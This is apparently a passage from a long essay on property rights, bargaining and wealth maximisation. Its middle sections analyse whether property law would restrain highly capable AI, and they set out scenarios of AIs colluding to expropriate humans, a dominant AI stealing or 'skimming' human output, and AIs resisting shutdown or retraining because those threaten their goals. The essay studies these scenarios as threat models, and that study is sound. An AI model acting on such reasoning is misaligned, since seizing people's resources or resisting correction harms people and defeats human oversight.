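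The pattern alone doesn't show that anyone lost a bargain. A factory may choose a poor district because the land is cheap, and a poor family may move next to a factory because the rent is low. Politics also affects where polluting sites go. In 1978, someone illegally dumped oil containing toxic PCBs along 210 miles of North Carolina roads, and the state needed somewhere to bury the contaminated soil. It considered a publicly owned landfill in Chatham County, where 6.4 per cent of families were poor, and a foreclosed private property in Warren County, where 24.9 per cent were.

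The state put the landfill in Warren County even though the water table was shallow and people nearby drank from private wells. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that Chatham's residents had a say because their site was publicly owned, while Warren's residents had none because theirs was private. Private property worked against the neighbours here because someone else owned the land. The landfill later leaked, and cleaning up the soil cost $18 million.

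### Dworkin against Posner

Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic study of law, defended willingness to pay as a moral standard. He argued that judges should maximise wealth, by which he meant that each thing should go to whoever is willing and able to pay most for it. When bargaining is too costly, he thought, a court should give the right to the party that would have bought it.

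In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that wealth in this sense has value in itself. He imagined that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2 and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, who pays nothing. By Posner's measure, society is $1 richer and has also avoided the expense of haggling.

Amartya's higher bid may suggest that he wants the book more, so Dworkin added some details. Derek is poor, ill and miserable, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 on the off chance that he will read it one day. The transfer now makes the two of them much less happy in total, but measured wealth still rises by $1. Dworkin saw no more value in the higher bidder having the book than in whoever came first in the alphabet having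 it.

Dworkin also saw the difficulty with the two prices. Someone who wins the chance to buy Wimbledon tickets for £5 might refuse £50 for them, yet would not have paid £20 to get them. He suggested that a transfer should count as an increase in wealth only if the new holder would pay more than the old holder would accept, and would also refuse to sell it back for what the old holder would pay. In the smoke example, no transfer of the right passes this test. The factory would pay $80 for a right that the neighbour values at $100, and she would pay $40 for one that the factory values at $80, so the standard does not determine who should hold the right. Dworkin thought this tolerable if it didn't happen too often, but for people with very little money it will happen whenever something important is at stake.

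Posner replied to Dworkin in *The Value of Wealth* (1980) and returned to the dispute in *The Economics of Justice* (1981). He argued that his theory does not favour tyrants, because under it a real sale should take place wherever one is practical, and people have rights that others must pay for. A and B's actual sale proves that the buyer values the thing more. Dworkin had anticipated this reply and called it evasive. On Posner's account, Derek has a right to his book only because a system of such rights makes society richer. If a tyrant could take the book secretly, without weakening that system, the theory would give him no reason not to.

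Posner also argued that wealth maximisation restrains cruel people better than utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A utilitarian might have to count a sadist's pleasure, whereas under Posner's standard the sadist can spend only what he owns and must pay his victims whatever they demand. The economist Peter Hammond, reviewing the book in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization* (1982), accepted that this protects people who can exercise rights, but asked what it does for animals or young children. A limit set by the sadist's own wealth also offers little protection if he is very rich.

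Posner thought critics exaggerated wealth effects. In his view, even a large legal reform, such as making drivers pay for all the accidents they cause, would not change prices enough to distort a comparison of total wealth before and after. Hammond replied that this was a factual claim for which Posner offered no figures. Economists had known since 1941 that tests of this kind can rank A above B and also B above A. Measuring everyone's willingness to pay from one fixed starting point would remove the contradiction, but Hammond thought it impractical. In a dispute like the one over the smoke, it would also mean first deciding who holds the right.

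Posner wrote that people who can't earn a minimum living are "entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone with wealth cares about them. He admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities" but thought no major ethical system avoided it. Hammond disagreed because utilitarians count such people, as does John Rawls, whose theory is based on the rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Posner rejected Rawls's approach partly because it admits the claims of unproductive people. Hammond compared the result of Posner's view to killing old sheep that no longer give enough wool.

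In a later essay, *Wealth Maximization Revisited* (1985), Posner relied more on long-run effects. He argued that rules which reward production and trade create the means to pursue other aims, including helping the poor. This defence is more plausible than treating wealth as good in itself, but such rules help Derek only if some of the extra wealth reaches him.

### The owner who has to sell

Suppose there is no tyrant and Amartya offers Derek $2.50 for the book. Derek accepts and buys his medicine. His property right worked as it should, since nobody could take the book without his agreement. Banning the sale would leave him worse off, because he would keep the book but go without the medicine.

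However, the price reflects Derek's illness more than it reflects the book. An owner's wealth does not limit what she may ask, but an urgent need for cash can push the price down. If the factory's neighbour has the right to clean air but owes a $60 medical bill on Friday, she may let the factory emit smoke for $60. A family offered a shale-gas lease in a bad year faces a similar choice.

The right is still worth having, because without it she would get the smoke and no money. A property rule lets her refuse the factory's offer, but she can do so only if she can manage without the money.

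### Outbid for rice

Derek and the neighbour at least receive offers, but a rich stranger can also harm people by buying what they need, without touching anything they own. This loss is a pecuniary externality, which Pigou would not tax because someone else gains what the loser loses.

Suppose ten sacks of rice reach a village market each week and sell for $6 each. Ten labourers, who each earn $10 a week, buy one sack each. Then five newcomers arrive who each want two sacks and would pay up to $50 per sack. The price rises to $11, the labourers stop buying, and the newcomers take all ten sacks.

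Nobody has stolen or damaged anything. The labourers keep their huts and their $10 but have nothing to eat. The newcomers didn't mean to hurt them and may not know they exist. The sellers take in an extra $50. By Posner's measure, society is $400 richer, because ten sacks have moved from people who would pay at most $10 each to people who would pay $50. The case is like that of Derek's book, except that every sale was voluntary.

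The labourers can't sue for nuisance, because the law doesn't treat outbidding someone as a wrong. If it did, anyone who lost a purchase to another buyer could sue that buyer. The price rise can still be inefficient, even though the sellers gain from it. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that price changes can cause inefficiency when some markets are missing, for example when labourers can't buy insurance against expensive rice.

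A high price also attracts supply. If traders can bring in more rice at $8 a sack, the price falls back to about $8 and everybody eats. Rich newcomers may also hire the labourers. The danger is greatest when supply can't grow, as with land, or can't grow fast enough, as with food in wartime.

### Bengal, 1943

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve in this way while the law protects everything they own. He defined a person's entitlements as the combinations of goods they can legally obtain with what they have, including their labour. Someone starves if none of those combinations contains enough food, however much food is in the shops.

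Sen's best-known case was the 1943 famine in British-ruled Bengal, which he estimated killed about three million people. He calculated that the rice supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Yet the wholesale price of rice rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August.

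Sen blamed much of the rise in rice prices on the war. The government was spending heavily, partly with newly printed money, and incomes rose in Calcutta, where many workers could also buy subsidised rice. Wages in the countryside lagged behind, and the work of farm labourers, fishermen and village craftsmen now bought far less rice. Sharecroppers were often nearly as poor as labourers but suffered much less, because they were paid with a share of the crop. Sen wrote that starvation deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance", meaning that people can starve even when everyone's legal property rights are respected.

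Other scholars dispute Sen's figures. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that the harvest statistics were too unreliable to support them, that Bengal was badly short of food, and that Sen's diagnosis could lead governments to move food around when they should import it. In 2003 the historian Mark Tauger pointed to evidence from rice research stations that fungal disease had severely damaged the 1942 crop. The famine also had causes outside the market. The authorities removed or destroyed thousands of boats to keep them from a Japanese invasion force, which directly deprived fishermen of their living.

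These criticisms weaken the claim that outbidding alone caused mass starvation when food was almost as plentiful as usual. They are less of a problem for Sen's account of who starved, because a rice shortage caused by a failed harvest doesn't explain why a labourer went hungry while a sharecropper nearby ate.

### Owning little among rich buyers

In an economy with far richer buyers, how well people with modest property are protected therefore depends on what they own. A family that grows its food on its own land can ignore the price of rice, and if richer buyers want the land, the family can refuse or sell at a high price. A family with the same wealth in cash has no such protection. A tenant may lose his home when the lease ends, even if everyone respects his rights throughout.

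Those who own nothing when the law assigns rights can't easily catch up later. Medema and Zerbe explain that when ranchers become liable for crop damage, the expected payments raise the price of neighboring farmland. Whoever owns that land at the time gets a windfall, while later buyers pay for the protection in the purchase price.

Many economists would respond to this problem by redistributing money rather than changing property law. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that an income tax redistributes more efficiently than legal rules do. A rule that favours poor litigants discourages people from earning more, just as a tax does, and it also distorts the activity it governs. Cash also lets recipients choose how to spend it. If the factory's neighbour had another $1,000, she might pay $90 to stop the smoke, or she might prefer to fix her roof.

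This argument is strong when only one of the rules wastes resources. In the smoke example both outcomes are efficient, so giving her the right wastes nothing by that standard. It also spares her from paying part of her new money to the factory.

The reply also depends on the money reaching the poor. A reader of The Big Questions imagined a canyon with a rich town on one side and a poor town on the other. Each rich resident would pay $15 for a guard rail that costs $10 a head, and each poor resident would pay $5. It is efficient to build the rail on the rich side only and spend the money saved on something the poor town prefers, such as a bus station worth $11 to each resident. But if the rich would pay $12 each for an opera house and there is money for only one more project, the opera house is the more efficient choice, and the poor town may get neither the rail nor the bus station.

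When supply is fixed, the transfers also have to be large. If the government gives each labourer in the rice village $30, they can bid $40 a sack, but the newcomers bid $41 and still take all the rice. With $45 each, the labourers can outbid them at about $51 a sack, but roughly $400 of the $450 total goes to the rice sellers. Rationing the rice would feed the labourers for less. If the government does use cash, a fixed allowance will buy a shrinking share of scarce goods as the richest buyers grow richer, whereas an allowance set as a share of total income will grow with the economy.

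## Third view: titles hold only while the strong gain from honouring them

The labourers who went without rice still had their huts and $10 each. They could rely on keeping both because a constable would have stopped anyone who tried to take them, and the newcomers did not command the constable. If the newcomers had commanded him, they could have taken the rice without paying $11 a sack, and the huts as well.

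On the third view, a title restrains the strong only while they do better by honouring it than by breaking it. Economists call such a pattern an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by abandoning it as long as the others keep to it. Two camps in the argument over highly capable AI share this view. Pessimists expect such systems to find human titles not worth honouring, while optimists expect them to keep honouring those titles because the systems will need the same rules for themselves.

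### A ruler's promise

A royal monopoly on salt brings a king $40 a year and costs his merchants $100 a year in lost trade. If they paid him $60 a year to open the trade, he would gain $20 a year and they would gain $40. According to the political Coase theorem, bargains like this should remove every wasteful policy, whoever holds power.

The economist Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why people often fail to strike such bargains with rulers. A court can enforce a contract between two merchants, but only the king can enforce a contract between merchants and himself. If they pay him $60 to end a monopoly, he can take the money and bring the monopoly back the next morning, so they don't pay. They might instead offer him a pension to give up the throne, but once he has no soldiers, they have no reason to keep paying it. He expects this, so he keeps the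 throne.

Paying in instalments helps, because the king loses next year's $60 if he cheats, but it stops helping when one side's power is growing quickly. For example, two groups might share an income of $100 a year equally, when the second will soon be strong enough to take $90 of it and can't commit to taking less. If the first group fights now, the war permanently cuts the income to $70, but the first group can expect to keep half, or $35 a year. If it doesn't fight, then even if the second group gives it the whole $100 in the first year, it gets only $10 a year after that. After four years it will have received $130, compared with $140 if it had fought. The war leaves both groups worse off than if they had kept sharing equally, but neither can make a promise that would prevent it.

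Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested in a laboratory how much commitment matters. Players who could bind themselves more firmly did better as a group, even when only some could do so and when doing so meant shifting political power. But only large improvements in commitment made a significant difference. Players with little ability to commit cooperated more than the theory predicted, perhaps because people bring some trust and decency into a laboratory. A stronger party without those habits might behave more as the theory predicts.

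### The city owned by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far more capable than people would wipe out humanity. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the book's online supplement, discusses what would happen in a city that legally belonged to mice. The mice are ordinary and make the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. By law, they own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit.

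Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power. The arrangement won't last, even if nobody can say when the revolution will come, because the mice can't make the humans worse off for ignoring their rights.

But lack of leverage can't be the whole explanation. A newborn can defend an estate no better than a mouse could, yet newborns inherit estates and keep them. Adults enforce the will, partly because they care about the child and partly because they want courts to enforce their own wills. The mice would be safer if humans had a similar reason to protect mouse property from other humans.

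Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AIs would gain from honouring human titles. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people. If one of them then robbed people, the other need not consider it untrustworthy. Similarly, nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hen. His neighbours will still lend him their tools, because they have never thought of hens as owners protected by the rule against theft.

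AIs might also be able to make agreements in ways that people can't. They might inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them all. People could not safely join in, because they couldn't tell a sound design from one built to cheat them. Or only one AI may matter, if the first to make some breakthrough overpowers its rivals or if several combine. Yudkowsky and Soares call whether this will happen a hard question, and their argument doesn't depend on the answer.

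The economist Randall Holcombe describes something similar in human politics. People who can bargain easily with one another form an elite and agree on policies that benefit its members, often at other people's expense. This is a problem for Krier's hope that easy bargaining will protect the weak, because if bargaining becomes easy for the strong first, they can use it to agree on whose property to take.

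### Retiring among strangers

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for the optimists in *Prefer law to values* (2009). Most of his students had told him they wanted future robots to be weak and short-lived, with no values of their own. Hanson thought this was the wrong thing to want. Someone who has to retire abroad looks for friends, low prices and safety from thieves, and doesn't much care how the locals answer surveys about their values. He argued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will be like these retirees, with few skills to sell but plenty of savings, and will need neighbours who respect property.

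Hanson's argument depends on the robots using the same law with people as they use among themselves. A country that protects its citizens' savings but lets them rob foreigners would be a bad place for a foreigner to retire. Hanson didn't explain in that essay why robots would keep to a single law.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, tried to explain why the strong would gain from honouring titles in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must first recruit a majority, and each person approached may report the plan. If the robbery succeeds, the robbers belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing its weakest members, and some of them may be next.

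The precedent deters a raid less when there is more to steal. Suppose a hundred equally strong AIs own $100 each, while people own $500 between them. If the AIs take it all and share it equally, each gains $5. An AI should refuse to join if it thinks the raid raises its chance of losing everything by more than about 5 percentage points. If people own $5,000, each AI gains $50 and should refuse only if the added risk exceeds about 33 points. On this reasoning, human titles would be least secure early on, when people still own nearly everything.

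Grace admits that compassion may explain some of what law seems to achieve. Nobody organises a majority to rob left-handed people, but few would want to. A better test is how well law protects people the majority would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. She suspects that even they usually do better with law than without it, though she has not looked into it closely.

### Why forty-nine states leave Alaska alone

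Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the fullest version of the argument from precedent. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He observes that non-federal property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly out of fondness for Alaskans, but mainly because people everywhere else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

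His evidence is Russia after 1918, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized grain from peasants. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 per cent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the seizures caused.

Assadi would therefore give property to AIs that have lasting goals. They could refuse work, earn wages, and own land or shares. An AI with savings has something to lose if property becomes insecure. Even one that cares only about paperclips might rather work and buy paperclips than risk a revolution.

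This works only if AIs have no better arrangement to switch to, and Assadi considers three alternatives. One is a single dominant AI that could keep everything for itself, and he accepts that property rights would not restrain it. In his essay, written at the end of 2025, he put the chance of AI rapidly improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips at 5 to 10 per cent. Much of his optimism depends on this estimate, which is a personal judgement based on what he calls extremely noisy data.

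The second arrangement would give property only to AIs that are superhumanly good at making agreements. Assadi replies that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't seize his cart. He also doubts that AIs would find agreement so easy. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and when two AIs build a third to enforce a treaty, either might hide a flaw in it.

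The third arrangement would give property only to AIs. Assadi asks why the world should divide between people and AIs when mixed groups of both could ally against other mixed groups. He thinks denying AIs rights would sharpen the division by giving them a shared grievance against all people.

### Filan's objections

Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on these points in episode 48 of AXRP, the AI safety podcast he hosts. His main objection was that the Alaskans work, whereas people in Assadi's future produce nothing and live off their investments. Property rights are useful because they encourage people to produce things, so AIs could take from the idle and leave every worker's property alone.

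The Russian evidence doesn't settle this, because the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it. Output would presumably fall much less if a government took only from owners who did no work.

Assadi answered with three grades of AI, A, B and C, of which A is the weakest. The A systems still have jobs after people have none, but they will one day lose those jobs to better systems and become idle owners too. If they help rob people for being useless, they help establish a rule that will later apply to them.

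Filan then supposed that the best AIs could never become obsolete, and that they do 60 per cent of the work while weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thought the weaker ones would see a raid on people as a warning, and might strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas the conquerors of Alaska could not turn it into more New Yorkers. Assadi replied that computers are easy to break, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own, and that small systems may always be best for simple, repetitive jobs. Filan expected valuable computers to be better protected, and they left that question open.

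This exchange leaves out a point that Grace had made. The A systems have reason to worry if the raiders take property from everyone who is useless, but much less if they take it from humans. An obvious boundary lets the raiders treat their victims as a special case, and there may be no comparable group within AI society for them to rob next. Grace therefore hoped for many kinds of robots, and of mixtures of robots and people, to blur the line. She warned especially against giving robots and people separate laws.

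Assadi can reply that "useless" is the more natural description once people have stopped working, or that people might upgrade themselves and keep their jobs. The strength of his argument still depends on how AIs would describe the victims, which nobody can know in advance.

Filan also worried that one AI seizing human property could tempt others to do the same. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. That would work if they caught the first offender before others concluded that the rule no longer held.

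Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He also expects some wars and partial seizures either way. So even on the optimists' account, individual owners could lose everything while humanity as a whole survived and stayed free.

### Protection through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, but they rely more on trade than on precedent. They argue that under present law, people and AIs with conflicting goals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither attacked. The payoffs might look like this, with the humans' listed first.

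| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs hold back, the humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AIs attack, the humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 each, though both would get 3 if neither attacked.

In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), law professor Peter Salib explained that the conflict arises because developers switch off or retrain an AI when they find it has the wrong goals. Either outcome is disastrous for those goals, so the AI has reason to escape or resist. If it tries, the whole legal system will support shutting it down.

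Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, so that humans and AIs could make many small, profitable deals. For example, an attack might bring an AI $1,000 but end trade worth $50 a year to it. If the AI values future income as much as present income, it gains more from peace as long as it expects the trade to last more than twenty years.

Their proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, for instance to maintain data centres, while Assadi's allows people to be completely idle. Trade could restrain even a single dominant AI if it needed workers. If there were many AIs, precedent could protect people with nothing to sell, but neither proposal protects idle people from a single AI.

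Assadi also thinks wages would encourage companies to build AIs with better goals, since a company could recover its costs only from AIs willing to hand over their pay. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to hand over its pay could probably also train it to leave people alone. Assadi agreed that property rights would then add little, but he expects AIs' goals to drift and wants the property system in place before they do.

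### Thompson's zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks how badly people would do as their position weakens. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. He works in symbols, but dollar figures that fit his assumptions make the reasoning easier to follow.

In the first case, the AI gains $5 by buying the zinc and $100 by stealing it. If people punish the theft, they recover the zinc and the AI loses $50. The theft costs people $80. If punishing it costs them $30, they will punish it, and the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc. If punishing it costs them $200, they won't, and the AI steals the zinc. Thompson concludes that people may sensibly tolerate small thefts.

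In the second case, the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but equally strong rivals are nearby. If it takes everything, it gets $100 this year, but people then move much of their production to a rival that takes less, and it gets only $10 a year after that. If it instead left people enough to make staying worthwhile, it could take $40 a year indefinitely, which Thompson calls skimming.

The choice between stealing and skimming depends on how much the AI values the future. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to it today, skimming is worth $400 in total and stealing only $190. If next year's dollar is worth 50 cents, stealing is worth $110 and skimming $80. The AI prefers skimming once next year's dollar is worth more than about 67 cents. It never trades, because trading brings in only $5 a year.

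In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The same calculation applies, because people who lose everything have little reason to mine more zinc. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output and so taxes them without ruining them. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax, if people would then produce enough extra to make up for its lost freedom. But this gives people little protection, and Thompson accepts that the same logic could produce a slave-owner who provides food and medicine because healthy slaves produce more.

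In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to preserve future output. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves the AI only $1 to gain by stealing. It could gain $3 by ignoring them and using its effort elsewhere, or it could pay them in advance for zinc they haven't yet mined and gain $5 when they deliver. It will pay if a dollar at delivery is worth at least 60 cents to it today. This arrangement avoids Acemoglu's problem because the stronger side pays first, so people don't have to trust its promise. But it requires everyone to avoid building up a stock, which would give the AI something to steal.

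Thompson concludes that complete plunder requires three conditions at once: nobody can punish the AI, people can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But he assumes that the AI needs people to go on producing. If it can run the mine with its own machines and earn $50 a year from it, his conclusion may no longer hold.

| Value today of next year's dollar | Tax people every year | Steal, then take what people still produce | Steal, then run the mine itself |
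|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $80 | $110 | $150 |
| 67 cents | $120 | $120 | $200 |
| 90 cents | $400 | $190 | $550 |

In the last column, patience no longer protects anyone. The AI does better by stealing however much it values the future.

Thompson replies that an AI which is better than people at everything may still leave mining to them, because its time is worth more on harder problems. By this principle of comparative advantage, people could usually produce something worth buying, but their output might still be worth less than the land and energy they use. If a family produces $50 of zinc a year on land that would bring the AI $60 in another use, the AI gains $10 a year by removing them. Grace begins her essay with the same calculation, and her only answer is that other AIs might object.

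### Harm that takes nothing

All these arguments are about stealing. The mill owner's smoke dirtied his neighbours' washing, though he didn't steal it and had no use for it. An AI that wants nothing from people might likewise ruin them by heating a river or draining the water under their farms. An argument that explains why it wouldn't rob them may not explain why it would avoid this kind of harm.

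Thompson thinks his model covers pollution. He argues that a government that can punish theft can also punish smoke, and that a patient monopolist would choose a sustainable level of it. The first claim is reasonable, though lung damage is harder to reverse than the theft of zinc. The second holds only to the extent that the AI shares in the loss. Suppose its smoke destroys $50 of human output a year, and a cleaner process would cost it $30. An AI that takes 80 per cent of what people produce loses $40 from the smoke, so it switches to the cleaner process. One that takes 40 per cent loses only $20, so it goes on polluting. One that takes nothing has no financial reason to prevent the damage at all. People are therefore safer from the smoke of an AI that takes most of their output than from the smoke of one that takes none.

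The other protections weaken in a similar way. Moving to a rival's territory or refusing to work punishes an AI only if it wants people's output.

Thompson suggests that people pay an AI that needs nothing from them to do less damage. He argues that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find the money. But the woman beside the factory had reason enough to pay and still couldn't afford to. People must also have something the AI will accept. It would accept money if it could spend it with other AIs, so paying it works only while the rest of the economy honours people's titles. Even then, an AI that nobody can punish might take the payment and go on polluting, or threaten to pollute more next year so that people pay it more.

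Fear of being next may be the weakest protection against incidental harm. Amazon leaves the ice cream man's cart alone, but it could put him out of business by building a depot across the only road to the beach. Other traders would not conclude that Amazon steals carts. Similarly, an AI that sees another AI's smoke kill a wheat field has little reason to worry about its own shares.

Looters choose their victims, and the next group may choose differently, whereas smoke harms whoever breathes it. AIs have reason to oppose harms they could also suffer, and data centres are vulnerable to floods, overheating and power cuts. A rule against flooding a neighbour's land could therefore protect a farm as well as a server hall. But AIs would have no such reason to forbid fumes that poison people but don't harm machines.

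Filan nearly raised this problem when he mentioned sloths, which lose their forests to people who mean them no harm. Assadi answered that sloths can't understand land ownership or negotiate for a reserve. People can do both, which helps them if the AI has to ask permission before it cuts down the trees, but doesn't give the AI a reason to ask.

A majority of AIs could also ruin people without taking or damaging their property. Suppose an AI earns 5 per cent of its land's value each year, while a family growing vegetables earns 1 per cent of the value of theirs. A 3 per cent land tax would leave the AI with a profit, but the family would have to cover the 2 per cent shortfall from elsewhere or sell. Because the tax applies equally to every owner, it gives no AI reason to fear that it will lose its own title next.

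Letting AIs own property might still help with incidental harm, for reasons that have little to do with precedent, because a court could take an AI's savings to pay damages. An AI that owns nothing has even less to fear from damages than Shavell's small chemical works did. If an AI with savings drained a person's well, that person could sue it, provided the strongest AIs still gained from obeying the courts.

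The courts would also have to regard the damage as a wrong. In a district that is almost entirely server halls, the hot exhaust and constant noise would come from a common and ordinary use of land, which the Tate ruling allows. A judge applying that ruling in good faith could find against the last family living there.

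## Do owners and polluters strike bargains?

Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser learn the legal rule and bargain from there. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, where cattle strayed into neighbours' crops. Ranchers were liable for the damage on some land but not on other land. If Coase's account had fitted these neighbours, the legal rule would have determined who paid for a fence. According to Farnsworth's *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, Ellickson found that the neighbours resolved these disputes by local ideas of how a good neighbour behaves, without starting from the legal rule.

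Such customs can protect a farmer whose neighbour expects to live beside him for thirty years, but a household facing a power company or a gas driller has to rely more on its legal title and on what it can negotiate.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In 1982, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran what is usually considered the first explicit test of the Coase theorem. They put people in groups of two or three and picked one or two of them at random as "controllers". A controller could choose alone from a list of outcomes that paid each person in the group different sums, much as a factory with the right to pollute can choose how much smoke to emit. The others could try to persuade the controller to choose differently and offer some of their own earnings in return. The experimenters enforced any contract.

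Suppose one outcome pays the controller $12 and the other player nothing, while another pays the controller $4 and the other player $10. The second is worth $2 more in total, and the other player can get it by paying the controller between $8 and $10. Deryugina and colleagues report that 89.5 per cent of the 114 decisions were efficient when there was one controller and everybody knew the payoffs. The rate was much lower when two people shared control or when players didn't know one another's payoffs.

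Many controllers also agreed to split the money evenly, which in this example would give them $7 instead of the $12 they could have taken. So the experiment couldn't separate people who wanted the largest total from people who wanted to be fair. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee redesigned it in 1985 so that cooperating paid each player individually, and players then reached the efficient result 97 per cent of the time. Later experimenters found that bargaining fails more often under time limits, when dealing costs money, or when one side knows something the other doesn't.

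This is good evidence that two people who can talk and make an enforceable contract usually find the available deal. But Hoffman and Spitzer's weaker player could always pay from what the deal would earn her, while the woman beside the smoky factory could not.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found that people traded less than expected even where wealth hardly mattered. In one of their experiments, published in 1990, they gave coffee mugs to 22 of 44 students at Cornell University and let the students trade. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about 11 should have changed hands. No more than four were sold in any of the four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, and the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The same students had traded freely in tokens with a fixed cash value, so they understood how the market worked.

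Farnsworth notes that experimenters routinely find such gaps, for binoculars and chocolate bars as well as mugs, but doubts that they affect large companies much, since a firm that regularly handles high stakes would lose money by thinking this way. If so, the gap mainly affects households. It might double the asking price of the $5 field, but that still wouldn't save the field. It also gives the factory's neighbour a reason besides poverty to offer less for clean air than she would demand to give it up.

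### After the judge has ruled

If bargaining corrects whatever a court decides, people should bargain after losing. Farnsworth asked the lawyers on both sides of twenty nuisance cases, all fought to judgment, whether their clients had bargained after the judgment. None had, and none of the lawyers thought the parties would have bargained if the other side had won. They explained that the parties loathed each other, or didn't regard their rights as something to sell.

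People who fight a neighbour all the way to judgment are probably angrier than most, and nobody has done a similar study of those who settle early. All twenty courts may also have given the right to the side that valued it more, leaving nothing to trade. Farnsworth concedes both points but still finds the uniformity striking. *Emotional bargaining after litigation* (2024) supports the anger explanation with evidence from a laboratory experiment that people reach fewer deals when something has already set them against each other.

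Defenders of the theorem can call hatred a transaction cost. Doing so preserves the theorem but does not help predict whether a factory and its neighbours will reach an agreement.

Who starts with the right can matter even when the parties have not quarrelled. In an Illinois programme that John Donohue studied, some unemployed people were promised $500 if they found a job and kept it for four months. For others, the employer would get the $500. People were far more likely to claim the money when it went directly to the worker, the weaker party it was meant to help, even though worker and employer could have shared it in either case. Perhaps few jobseekers wanted to begin an interview by mentioning that they came with a subsidy.

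### When the victims are many

Smoke usually harms more than one person. Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva showed in 2016 that when either side has more than one party, bargaining may fall short of the efficient result because some people free-ride, leaving others to pay for something that benefits everyone.

Suppose ten neighbours live beside a factory that has the right to pollute. The factory could fit up to three filters, each worth $6 to every neighbour. The first costs $20, the second $40 and the third $55, and the factory will fit any filter the neighbours pay for. Since the ten together gain $60 from each filter, all three are worth buying. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $11.50 for $18 worth of cleaner air and ends up $6.50 ahead.

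If one of them stays at home, the other nine gain only $54 from the third filter, so they drop it but still buy the first two. The one at home gets $12 worth of cleaner air for nothing, which is better than $6.50. The others can work this out too, and the group shrinks until four are left. Those four together gain $24 from the first filter, so they buy only that one. None of the four will leave, because the remaining three would gain only $18 and buy nothing.

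The neighbours are better off than they would be with no filters, which fits Ellingsen and Paltseva's finding that such bargains improve matters without reaching the best result. The bargain falls short because each neighbour does better if somebody else pays, not because meetings are expensive.

A neighbour who holds a right to clean air under a property rule can refuse to allow pollution without recruiting anyone else. Free-riding mostly hurts victims who have to pay the polluter to stop. It can also hurt a victim who has a right but must sue to enforce it, because an injunction clears the air for the whole street, including neighbours who didn't help pay for the case. This is one reason the anglers needed a common fund.

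Bargaining can fail even when the parties are wealthy. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied oil companies that drilled into the same underground pool, where each had reason to pump fast before its rivals drained the oil. As Deryugina and colleagues summarise their work, four or five companies could negotiate an agreement among themselves, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and more than twelve could not agree even on that. The companies had lawyers, engineers and a shared gain to divide, but some knew things about the field that others did not, which made agreement harder.

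### Cheshire, Ohio

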